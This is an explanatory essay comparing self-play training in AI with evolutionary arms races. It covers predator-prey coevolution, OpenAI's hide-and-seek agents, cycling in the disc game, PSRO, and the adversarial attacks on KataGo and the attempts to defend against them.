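# How Self-Play Training Differs from Evolutionary Arms Races, and Which Differences Matter

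## What are evolutionary arms races and self-play, and why are they compared?

An evolutionary arms race is a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations between living things whose interests conflict. For example, when predators get faster, mainly the faster prey survive to breed, and the slower predators then go hungry. Self-play trains a computer program at a game by having it play against itself, its own past versions or closely related programs, and learn from the results. They are compared because, in both, the difficulty of the problem one side faces depends on how good the other side has become, and nobody has to design the next problem.

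Researchers have compared the two for decades, usually in the hope that simulated competition would produce some of the complexity found in nature. Two groups made the modern case for this. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) proposed in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that learners which compete and cooperate can keep giving one another new problems. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had simulated players play hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, and the players learned to build shelters, break into them and then secure them again. Both groups cite the same 1979 biology paper.

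### Arms races in nature

Natural selection occurs when members of a species differ in ways that their offspring can inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Fitness depends on the organism's traits and environment, and nobody sets it.

Much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms. *This Week's Citation Classic* (evilutionarybiologist, 2008) reprints a passage in which Darwin illustrates this with the dandelion. Its plumed seed is an advantage because the ground is already thick with other plants, though the plume looks like an adaptation to the air. Biologists call it coevolution when two or more populations evolve and each changes the selection acting on the others.

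*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes a kind of coevolution in which an adaptation in one lineage (predators, say) changes the selection on another (their prey), which evolves a counter-adaptation. If the effect runs in both directions, the result may be a runaway escalation, which Dawkins and Krebs call an arms race. Part of the idea's appeal was that it could give evolution a direction. In an extract quoted in *101 evolutionary arms races and life* (Wadhawan, 2013), they point out that a change of climate pushes a species one way for a while, and the next change is as likely as not to push it back. Rivals that keep adapting push the same way for much longer.

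Newts and garter snakes along the Pacific coast of North America are a well-measured example of an arms race. Newts of the genus *Taricha* carry tetrodotoxin in their skin, a poison that blocks the channels nerves and muscles use to pass on signals. Some newts hold up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, but the common garter snake still eats them. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared the two animals at 28 places across more than 2,000 kilometres. Snakes tended to be more resistant where the newts were more toxic (a rank correlation of 0.71), and some snake populations had 10 to 1,000 times the resistance of related species. *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability* (2018) reports that snakes in California and the Pacific Northwest evolved resistance separately, through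 similar changes to the same muscle channel.

The newts also show that a race keeps going only while small improvements help. If some newts in a place can stop some of the snakes, a bit more toxin helps a newt and a bit more resistance helps a snake. If every snake can eat every newt, extra toxin doesn't help a newt, and selection on both sides stops until mutation or migration brings in new variants. Hanifin and colleagues found ten places like that, all with the snakes ahead. At six of them, the newts had little or no toxin and the snakes had no more resistance than their ancestors, so perhaps no race ever started. At the other four, the newts were very toxic and the snakes very resistant, and the snakes seem to have won, at least for now.

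Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether they run between species or within one, and by whether the two sides are doing different things (asymmetric) or the same thing (symmetric). Cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use are in an asymmetric race between species. Queen and worker ants, which contest how the colony divides its parental investment, are in an asymmetric race within a species. Males competing with other males are in a symmetric race within a species. Dawkins and Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead of escalating. Both sides of a race within a species draw on one gene pool, so a gene that helps a queen in one generation may be carried by a worker in the next.

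They also asked which side ought to get ahead. The rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so selection should bear harder on the rabbit. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, turned this "life–dinner principle" into equations and found that other factors easily override it. In their first model, selection is stronger on the prey only if

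$$b < (ap)^2 \cdot \frac{N_y}{N_x} \cdot \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

Here $b$ measures how sensitive predators are to starvation, $a$ is how often each predator attacks, and $p$ is the share of attacks that succeed. $N_y$ and $N_x$ are the numbers of predators and prey, and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_x$ are their death rates from other causes. Prey usually outnumber predators, often heavily, so the right-hand side is small and the condition is hard to meet. For example, a rabbit that seldom meets a fox is under little pressure to outrun one, even though an encounter could kill it.

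Because both sides improve, neither may look more successful than before. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarizes it as the idea that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness stays the same. This makes progress hard to measure, because a predator's capture rate can stay flat through a long period of rapid change, as can a game-playing program's score against an opponent that is also improving.

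Coevolution does not always involve escalation. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), coevolving predators and prey moved through a range of behaviours without escalating, and increasingly intelligent strategies still evolved. Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways an arms race can end, and they were careful not to suggest that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

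### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The learner, or agent, is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. In modern work a neural network computes the policy, and the numbers inside the network, its weights, fix what the policy is. The designer chooses a reward, which is a score that depends on what happens, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. In the notation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, training aims to maximise the expected value of

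$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Baker and colleagues used 0.998, so a reward 240 steps away still counted for about 62% of its face value.)

With one agent in an unchanging world, the problem stays put. Add a second learner and it starts to move, since part of the first agent's world is now another policy that is itself changing. Self-play fills the opponent's seat with the learner's own policy, present or past. One round goes roughly like this:

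1. *Play.* The current policy controls one side and the chosen opponent controls the other. At each time step every agent receives its observation, its policy gives a probability to each available action, and the agent takes an action drawn from those probabilities.
2. *Reward.* The rules of the game turn what happened into a score for each side. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.
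3. *Weight update.* The algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had expected from that situation. It shifts the weights so that actions which did better than expected become more probable, and the others less so. The algorithm in the hide-and-seek experiment keeps these shifts small: it gives no extra credit for pushing an action's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or below 0.8 times, in one go.
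4. *New opponent.* In the simplest version the updated policy becomes its own next opponent. Other versions draw opponents from a store of past policies, partly because an agent that trains only against its latest self can end up going in circles.

Then the next round begins, against an opponent that has usually improved. The weight update takes the place of the differences in survival and breeding found in nature, so nothing has to die or reproduce.

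In *MatrixWorld*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2023) classify self-play as a competitive form of coevolution. They define coevolution as a process in which an individual's score depends on which others it meets. This definition covers a pair of game-playing networks as well as a newt and a snake.

### The argument for autocurricula

Leibo and colleagues argue that if intelligence is the ability to do well in many different and complex environments, an agent can become only as intelligent as its environments require. In AI research, somebody has to build those environments. They call the engineering problem of producing enough interesting ones the "problem problem", and compare the work to designing video games.

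Their example is a game of Go with one player, who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. With nobody in the way, the best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes one that people have studied for thousands of years. The board and the aim are the same, so all the extra difficulty comes from the opponent.

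Leibo and colleagues think that life got around the problem problem because any species' innovation changes the environment to which other species must adapt. For example, early photosynthesisers added oxygen to the air, which allowed oxygen-breathing organisms to evolve. They call the general case an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another without a designer choosing it.

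Leibo and colleagues describe how such a sequence can produce new behaviour, through what they call "exploration by exploitation". Selection and reinforcement learning are both good at refining a behaviour that already works a little, but not at getting a complicated one started, because the chance of stumbling on the whole behaviour is tiny. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to make the agent explore, that is, to try actions that currently look worse in case they turn out better. In exploration by exploitation, the agent instead keeps doing whatever looks best. Because its rival has changed, the old best behaviour no longer works, and following the reward now leads the agent into situations it has never been in.

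An agent has to learn both which strategy to use, such as barricading the door, and which sequence of elementary movements will carry it out. Each kind of learning prompts more of the other. When a rival switches strategy, the best reply changes too, and the agent has to master a new sequence of movements. Even a few changes of strategy can therefore require a lot of new skill.

This is a hypothesis illustrated with examples, as its proponents acknowledge. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." A contest like rock-paper-scissors can keep setting the same few challenges, with each player unlearning what it knew two rounds ago. They add that the mechanism isn't unique to humans, so it can hardly explain by itself why human innovations accumulate as they do. They point to humans' long cultural memory to explain that.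 Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that in arms races generally, a new challenge need not be harder, and adapting to it need not make anyone more capable.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known attempt to observe an autocurriculum. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly generated walls and rooms. Agents can move, grab an object, or lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and for the first 40% the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, each hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the play area lose 10. The reward does not depend on whether agents touch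 the boxes or ramps.

Training passed through six stages.

| Stage | What the agents learned to do | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | from the beginning |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and shelter inside | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there first | about 110 million |
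| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | after that |

Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last, since the seekers seemed to have no tool left. Box surfing, the fifth stage, works because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it is off the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The discovery was ingenious, but it relied on a quirk that a designer would probably have removed.

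The network was small, with 1.6 million weights, but in the timed runs it took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Training failed when Baker and colleagues processed the experience in much smaller batches. During training only, the part of the system that estimated future reward could see the whole world, including what was hidden from the agent. When they removed this extra information, agents with the same computing budget never got past stage 3.

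The hiders and seekers all shared one set of weights, and each agent's observations indicated which team it was on. To check whether the six stages were an artefact of a single network playing itself, Baker and colleagues gave every agent its own weights. All six stages appeared again, though they took more experience to reach, so the progression did not depend on the two sides sharing a network.

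It did need a varied enough world. With random walls, the six stages appeared even when each team had only one member. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four stages and teams of one reached only two, with the lone hider running away and holding a box as a shield. The teams competed equally hard in every version, so the number of stages must have depended a good deal on what the world gave them to use.

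To compare competition with curiosity alone, the researchers also trained agents on a reward for reaching rarely visited states. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the state included only the boxes' positions, but far less when it included everything an agent could observe, presumably because a complicated scene can be new in so many uninteresting ways. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use boxes and ramps without anyone telling them that these objects mattered. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that autocurricula can guide exploration.

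The evidence for general ability is weaker. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with curiosity-trained agents and agents trained from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks (locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites). They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had gone behind a wall. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they only matched the agents trained from scratch and took a little longer to get there, which is surprising because they had already spent hundreds of millions of episodes around shelters. Policies from later stages had better memory for places, with a 20% gain between the first and sixth stages on the lock-and-return task. But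 on the construction tasks, agents from stage 1, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the rest. The researchers guess that the skills exist but are so entangled in the network that further training cannot easily separate them.

They also write that the space of strategies in this game is "inherently bounded", and they did not expect agents to go beyond the six stages. They hope that in richer worlds, simple rules and competition "could lead to open-ended growth in complexity". Growth is open-ended if it can keep producing new and more complex adaptations without reaching a plateau. The six stages are enough to show that agents can set each other a sequence of problems, each depending on the one before, but not whether such a sequence could continue forever.

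### The argument in steps

Neither group sets out its reasoning as a list of premises. Put together, though, the argument from competition to open-ended intelligence needs something like these six:

1. When one competitor improves, its rivals face a new problem, so competitors go on setting one another problems without a designer.
2. The new problems keep calling for new abilities. They do not settle down or merely repeat.
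3. The world in which the competitors meet has room for an unlimited number of further moves and countermoves.
4. The process that changes the competitors, whether selection or training, can find solutions to the problems, and it preserves enough of them, in enough variety, for later ones to build on.
5. The abilities that win the contest amount to general intelligence, or grow into it, and are of use outside the contest.
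6. Competition of this kind did most of the work in producing intelligence in nature, and self-play reproduces the parts of it that mattered.

If all six premises hold, agents that compete in a rich enough simulation should become more intelligent without limit. Someone could give up premise 6 and still defend the rest by arguing that self-play may work for reasons of its own. But much of the confidence in the argument comes from premise 6, because nobody has yet watched an artificial autocurriculum run without end, and evolution looks like a case where one did. Premise 6 also goes further than the biology behind it. Baker and colleagues credit coevolution and competition with the vast complexity and diversity of life on Earth, and cite Dawkins and Krebs, who made a much weaker claim about arms races.

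The two processes differ in many respects. A self-play agent usually faces itself or a near copy, while a newt faces another species, the snake. A designer chooses the agent's reward, unlike an organism's fitness. The rules of a simulation stay the same, while organisms change the environment that they and others live in. Nature has separate species, which can go extinct, while self-play often has one policy or a handful. Population sizes and the amount of search also differ. A trained network passes on its weights whole, but an animal passes on a genome, and its young must learn for themselves. Evolution has several times combined independent organisms into larger individuals, such as multicellular bodies. Humans, at least, inherit culture as well as genes.

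## Does it matter that the opponent is a copy of the learner?

In the simplest kind of self-play, one set of weights controls both players, so an update that makes one player better makes its opponent better in the same way. Snakes and newts have separate gene pools, so a mutation that spreads among the snakes affects the newts only by changing the selection on them.

Near-copies compete in nature too. Two stags fighting over hinds carry mostly the same genes, and a gene that makes stags better fighters will spread to their sons' rivals as well. Stags still differ from one another more than two copies of a network do, because sexual reproduction gives each a different combination of genes. Queen and worker ants are a closer match for the hide-and-seek agents, because one genome can usually produce either caste, just as OpenAI's single network could play hider or seeker. Self-play differs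 most from races between species, where the two sides have different genes, bodies and ways of life.

### What a copy is good for

A copy is always exactly as strong as the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why this helps, using the formula behind chess ratings:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (f(v) - f(w))}}$$

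Here $f(v)$ and $f(w)$ are the two players' ratings and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. An agent learns from whether small changes to its policy win it more games. Against a much weaker opponent, it already wins nearly every game, so small changes have little effect on its results. If it wins 99% of its games, a small rise in rating adds only about a twenty-fifth as much to its chance of winning as it would against an equal. A copy is as strong as the learner, so playing against one keeps the learner where a small rise in rating adds the most to its chance of winning.

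Natural opponents aren't guaranteed to be evenly matched. In some places the snakes have got so far ahead of the newts that their arms race seems to have stopped. That can't happen between a learner and its current copy, because neither can get ahead of the other, so in this respect a copy is better than a natural opponent.

### Games that go round in circles

The rating formula assumes that players can be ranked, so that anyone who beats the best player also beats everyone below. Plenty of games don't work like that. Balduzzi and colleagues write $\phi(v, w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, for example its probability of winning minus one half. In a zero-sum game between equals, $\phi(v, w) = -\phi(w, v)$. They prove that every game of this form is the sum of two parts:

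- In the transitive part, the score is a difference in ratings, $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. An agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them.
- In the cyclic part, each agent's average score over all possible opponents is zero. An agent that does better against some opponents must do worse against others.

Most real games have both transitive and non-transitive parts. Self-play relies on the transitive part, because it uses a win over the previous version as evidence of progress against all earlier versions.

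The simplest purely cyclic example is what Balduzzi and colleagues call the disc game. A strategy is a point in a disc, which we can take to have radius 1. The score of $v = (v_1, v_2)$ against $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

Suppose an agent starts at $(1, 0)$ and plays a copy of itself. Against $(1, 0)$, the score of any strategy $v$ works out as $-v_2$, so the agent can win by lowering its second coordinate, which takes it clockwise around the rim. From its new position, the best direction is clockwise again. In general, a strategy on the rim beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it in the anticlockwise direction. If the agent moves 10 degrees at a time, its training goes like this:

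| Steps taken | Position | Score against the previous version | Score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 9 | (0, −1) | 0.17 | 1 |
| 18 | (−1, 0) | 0.17 | 0 |
| 27 | (0, 1) | 0.17 | −1 |
| 36 | (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0 |

Every version beats the one before it by the same margin, so testing each version only against its predecessor would show 36 improvements in a row. But after three quarters of a turn, the agent loses to its original self by the largest possible margin, and nine steps later it is back where it began. The agent has made no overall progress despite its run of wins, whereas in a Red Queen race steady scores can conceal real progress.

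Giving the two players separate weights would not stop the cycling. Suppose two different agents start near the centre of the disc, and each moves in very small steps towards whatever beats the other. The sum of their position vectors rotates clockwise and the difference rotates anticlockwise, without either changing length, so both agents trace closed loops forever. The cycling comes from the game combined with training only against the opponent's latest version. Two species that adapt only to each other's current form could cycle in the same way.

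### Playing against the past

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all of its versions so far, weighted equally. It therefore can't gain by beating the latest version if it loses to the older ones.

The disc game shows exactly how much this helps. Because the score is a simple sum, playing against a mixture of strategies gives the same result on average as playing against their average point. The best reply to that average is the point on the rim at a right angle to it. Add up the positions of the first $t$ versions. Each new version is an arrow of length 1 at a right angle to the sum so far, so by Pythagoras it adds 1 to the square of the sum's length. After $t$ versions the sum has length $\sqrt{t}$, and the average has length

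$$\frac{\sqrt{t}}{t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

This is also the most that any opponent can score against the mixture. An opponent can win by 1 against a single version, but by only 0.1 against a mixture of a hundred. As versions are added, the mixture approaches the centre of the disc, which ties with everything.

This protection applies to the mixture, a player who picks one of the hundred versions at random before each game. The newest version alone is still on the rim, where the right opponent beats it by 1. More generally, in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium if every reply is the best possible one. In such a game, a Nash equilibrium is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. For games between neural networks, Balduzzi and colleagues report that the method does well in practice, but they do not know how it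 affects the range of strategies a population covers.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, are a more selective way to use the past. In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues describe first, each round has three steps:

1. Play all the stored policies against one another and record the scores in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mixture of stored policies that no stored policy can beat.
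3. Train a new policy against that mixture and add it to the store.

If the game is transitive, the mixture is just the strongest policy and the method reduces to self-play. If the game has cycles, a new policy has to do well against the whole mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any new policy that beats the mixture can do something that no blend of the stored policies could. If there are finitely many strategies and the training step finds a winning reply whenever one exists, the process eventually stops, and only when nothing beats the mixture. If the process starts from $(1, 0)$ in the disc game and uses perfect replies, it needs at most three more strategies. An even mixture of the four is then equivalent to playing the centre.

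A population can become unbeatable long before it is good at winning. Suppose three strategies close to the centre beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. Their mixture is already unbeatable, so PSRO has nothing to train towards, even though the same three strategies further out would win far more decisively against an opponent that always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose a variant in which each policy in the mixture trains only against those it already beats or ties with. The variant ignores an agent's weaknesses because correcting them would make the three strategies more alike. Training rock to do better against paper, for example, makes it more like scissors.

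The researchers tested the methods on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area takes it, and whoever takes more areas wins. With equal numbers of training steps, their variant did best and ordinary self-play did worst. But ordinary self-play returns only its final agent. When the researchers kept every version it had produced, self-play did slightly better than both fictitious self-play and the basic form of PSRO, though in a second game it still came last, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, then, much of the benefit came just from keeping old copies.

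All these guarantees depend on the step in which a new policy learns to beat the old ones. If a winning reply exists and training doesn't find it, the population will look unbeatable when it isn't.

### The hole in KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The open-source Go program KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search looks ahead from those suggestions, and the network is then trained to match the moves the search selects. By 2022, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor and was far stronger than any human.

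Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate network solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random weights and played against frozen versions of KataGo, first early, weak ones and then stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

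The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo had. It got KataGo to pass too soon, then ended the game while ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then ran the same attack on the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo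 examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Most amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle resembles rock-paper-scissors, but it occurs at a level of play where one theory of games predicts that players should fall into a ranking. A team member who is an expert Go player studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start.

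KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, gives a plausible account of how so much self-play could miss this, though he says it is oversimplified. The network seems to judge whether a group is safe by following the stones outward in every direction and adding up the empty points it meets until it reaches the group's ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and rates the ring as much safer than it is. The shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions from ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything more complicated.

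Playing a copy probably makes this worse. To punish a bad ring, the opponent has to recognise that it can be captured, and KataGo's opponent misjudged rings in the same way KataGo did. Neither player had much reason to steer towards these positions or to avoid them, so the positions stayed rare in the training games and the network had little chance to learn from them.

### Attempts to close the hole

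From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but versions of it won again after training further against the new KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. Results for the defended programs, with the original attack for comparison, were as follows:

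| Program under attack | Adversary | Positions searched per move by the program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
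| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Go program with a different type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

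In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly gives up two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier board position. The attack works less well when KataGo searches further.

The nine-round defence was a real arms race between separate networks. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the new defender. Each side could beat the other's versions from all earlier rounds, so the two were not cycling through the same strategies. But the final defender still lost often to the final adversary, and also to a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The nine rounds did help somewhat, since the new adversary did badly once the defender searched more deeply.

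The nine rounds of escalation achieved less than their number might suggest, though. Every adversary in the series used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but to a human these differences are slight and make defence no harder. The defender seems to have learned to handle each kind of ring it met without learning what they had in common. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that people can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while the network needs examples of nearly every combination. He says that KataGo now judges the great majority of ring positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. This case is discouraging for anyone hoping that competition will keep producing new abilities, because the adversary could keep setting new problems that were all much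 the same.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works mainly by combining information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself and reached the level of top human players when it searched deeply, but it had the same weakness. When it searched 512 positions per move, the original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5% of games, and an adversary retrained against it won most games.

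Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, though they do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. Some evidence supports the more general weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. On 24 games from the original attack, they put the probability of a successful attack at 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for one that alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. The convolutional network's result suggests that a network can acquire the blind spot without playing a copy of itself, presumably because rings are rare in human games too. The lower figure suggests that a better network design could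 still help, although stored games are a much easier test than a new adversary trained against the network.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary analysis, however, and a program can improve a great deal at ordinary Go and still lose to an adversary trained to beat it, as KataGo did in 2022.

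### Would separate weights be enough?

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the same six stages appeared when the agents had separate weights, which is evidence that the problem isn't simply that both players share their weights. But the researchers were checking which strategies emerged, and they did not train new opponents to look for weaknesses that all the agents shared.

Other groups trained the Go programs Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo independently of KataGo, and KataGo's developer found that both had great trouble with rings. The adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without practicing against either. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. If KataGo had trained against Leela Zero, its opponent would have had entirely separate weights but much the same blind spot. Networks that learn by similar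 methods from similar games are likely to pick up similar shortcuts, and different starting weights do little to prevent this.

The adversary that found KataGo's weakness differed from KataGo in more than its weights. Its training did not reward general skill at Go, so it could focus entirely on strange positions that a strong player would avoid. KataGo did not change while the adversary trained, and the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. A second KataGo, even one trained separately, would have had none of these advantages.

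Separate species already have some of this difference. A newt doesn't hunt, move or feed like a snake, and it has no reason to compete only in the ways snakes compete with one another. Competition within a species doesn't provide the same variety. Birds on islands without land predators competed with one another for food and mates for many thousands of years, and many were still helpless when rats and cats arrived. So the relevant difference from nature is how differently the rivals behave and what each stands to gain. Separate gene pools help produce such differences over time, but separate weights may not if they are trained in the same way for the same reward.

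Copying is therefore a limited objection to the argument from competition to open-ended intelligence. KataGo became far stronger than any human by playing itself, so a copied opponent doesn't prevent great skill. But self-play failed to give KataGo a problem that amateurs can solve, and the argument depends on competitors continuing to pose problems of that kind. Designers can deal with cycling fairly well by keeping old versions. They can also attack shared blind spots by training opponents to look for them, but this takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Both research teams suggest methods that train a varied population, such as PSRO or the league of opponents behind the StarCraft program AlphaStar. Such a population would need at least one member whose training leads it to positions the others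 never reach.

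## Can a contest with a fixed reward keep posing new problems?

In self-play, a designer writes the reward before training starts and usually doesn't change it. A Go program, for example, might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss throughout training. Fitness in evolution depends on the environment, including other species, rather than on a preset formula. A newt's expected number of offspring depends on how many snakes live nearby and how resistant they are to its toxin.

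Fitness is also rarely zero-sum. A caught rabbit loses more than the fox gains, and a bee and the flower it pollinates both gain. The closest natural equivalent is competition within a population of constant size, where one variant's share can grow only if another's shrinks. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so training gives opponents no reason to cooperate. Designers can change that by choosing a different reward, and the hide-and-seek reward already favoured cooperation within each team. It is harder to tell whether agents trained on a fixed reward will eventually stop learning anything new.

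### A fixed rule and a moving target

The designer fixes the scoring rule, but the opponent changes from round to round, so a policy that wins now may lose later.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues. They trained one model by having it play simple text games against itself, and another by having it play against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

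| Training step | Win rate of the model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Win rate of the self-play model, playing its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The model with the fixed opponent found weaknesses to exploit, and then its performance on other tests levelled off. The self-play model never got an easy opponent. A self-play win rate near 50% doesn't prove that it was improving, since an agent going round the disc game in small steps would also win about half its games. Better evidence is that its average win rate across six games against a stronger Gemini model, which it had not faced in training, rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% afterward.

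### The spinning top

Whether training against a changing opponent produces lasting improvement depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest that the games people enjoy have a common shape. Its height is transitive strength, or how good a strategy is overall. Its width at any height is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. They argue that people keep playing a game only if practice makes them better, which requires height, and the game allows different styles, which requires width.

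The spinning top is narrow at both ends. Few strategies lose to everything, because losing reliably takes some skill. Near the best play, strategies have few weaknesses that a particular style can exploit, so results depend mostly on strength. Go and chess have no hidden information and no luck, so a perfect strategy exists. If it plays one game with each colour, it can't lose more games than it wins. Two perfect strategies therefore always come out level, so the cycles must disappear at perfect play.

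In the simplest version of the theory, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy beats everything in the layers below it, and every cycle lies within a single layer. From bottom to top, the layers get bigger and then smaller.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide by treating moves as a code. Suppose that each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then the game contains $2^n$ strategies (rounded down) whose results against one another follow any pattern of wins and losses we like. We can construct them as follows:

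1. Give each strategy a number, and give all of them the same table of who should beat whom.
2. Have each strategy use its opening moves to spell out its number, while it reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Have both strategies look up the result in the table and play to bring it about, which means that one of them loses on purpose.

In Go, Black can keep to one half of the board and White to the other, with 180 points each. A player can fill those points in 180! different orders, so the order can carry $\log_2(180!)$ bits, or about 1,094, which Czarnecki and colleagues round down to 1,000. Either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. If the table makes each strategy beat the one before it and the first beat the last, Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, a number with 302 digits.

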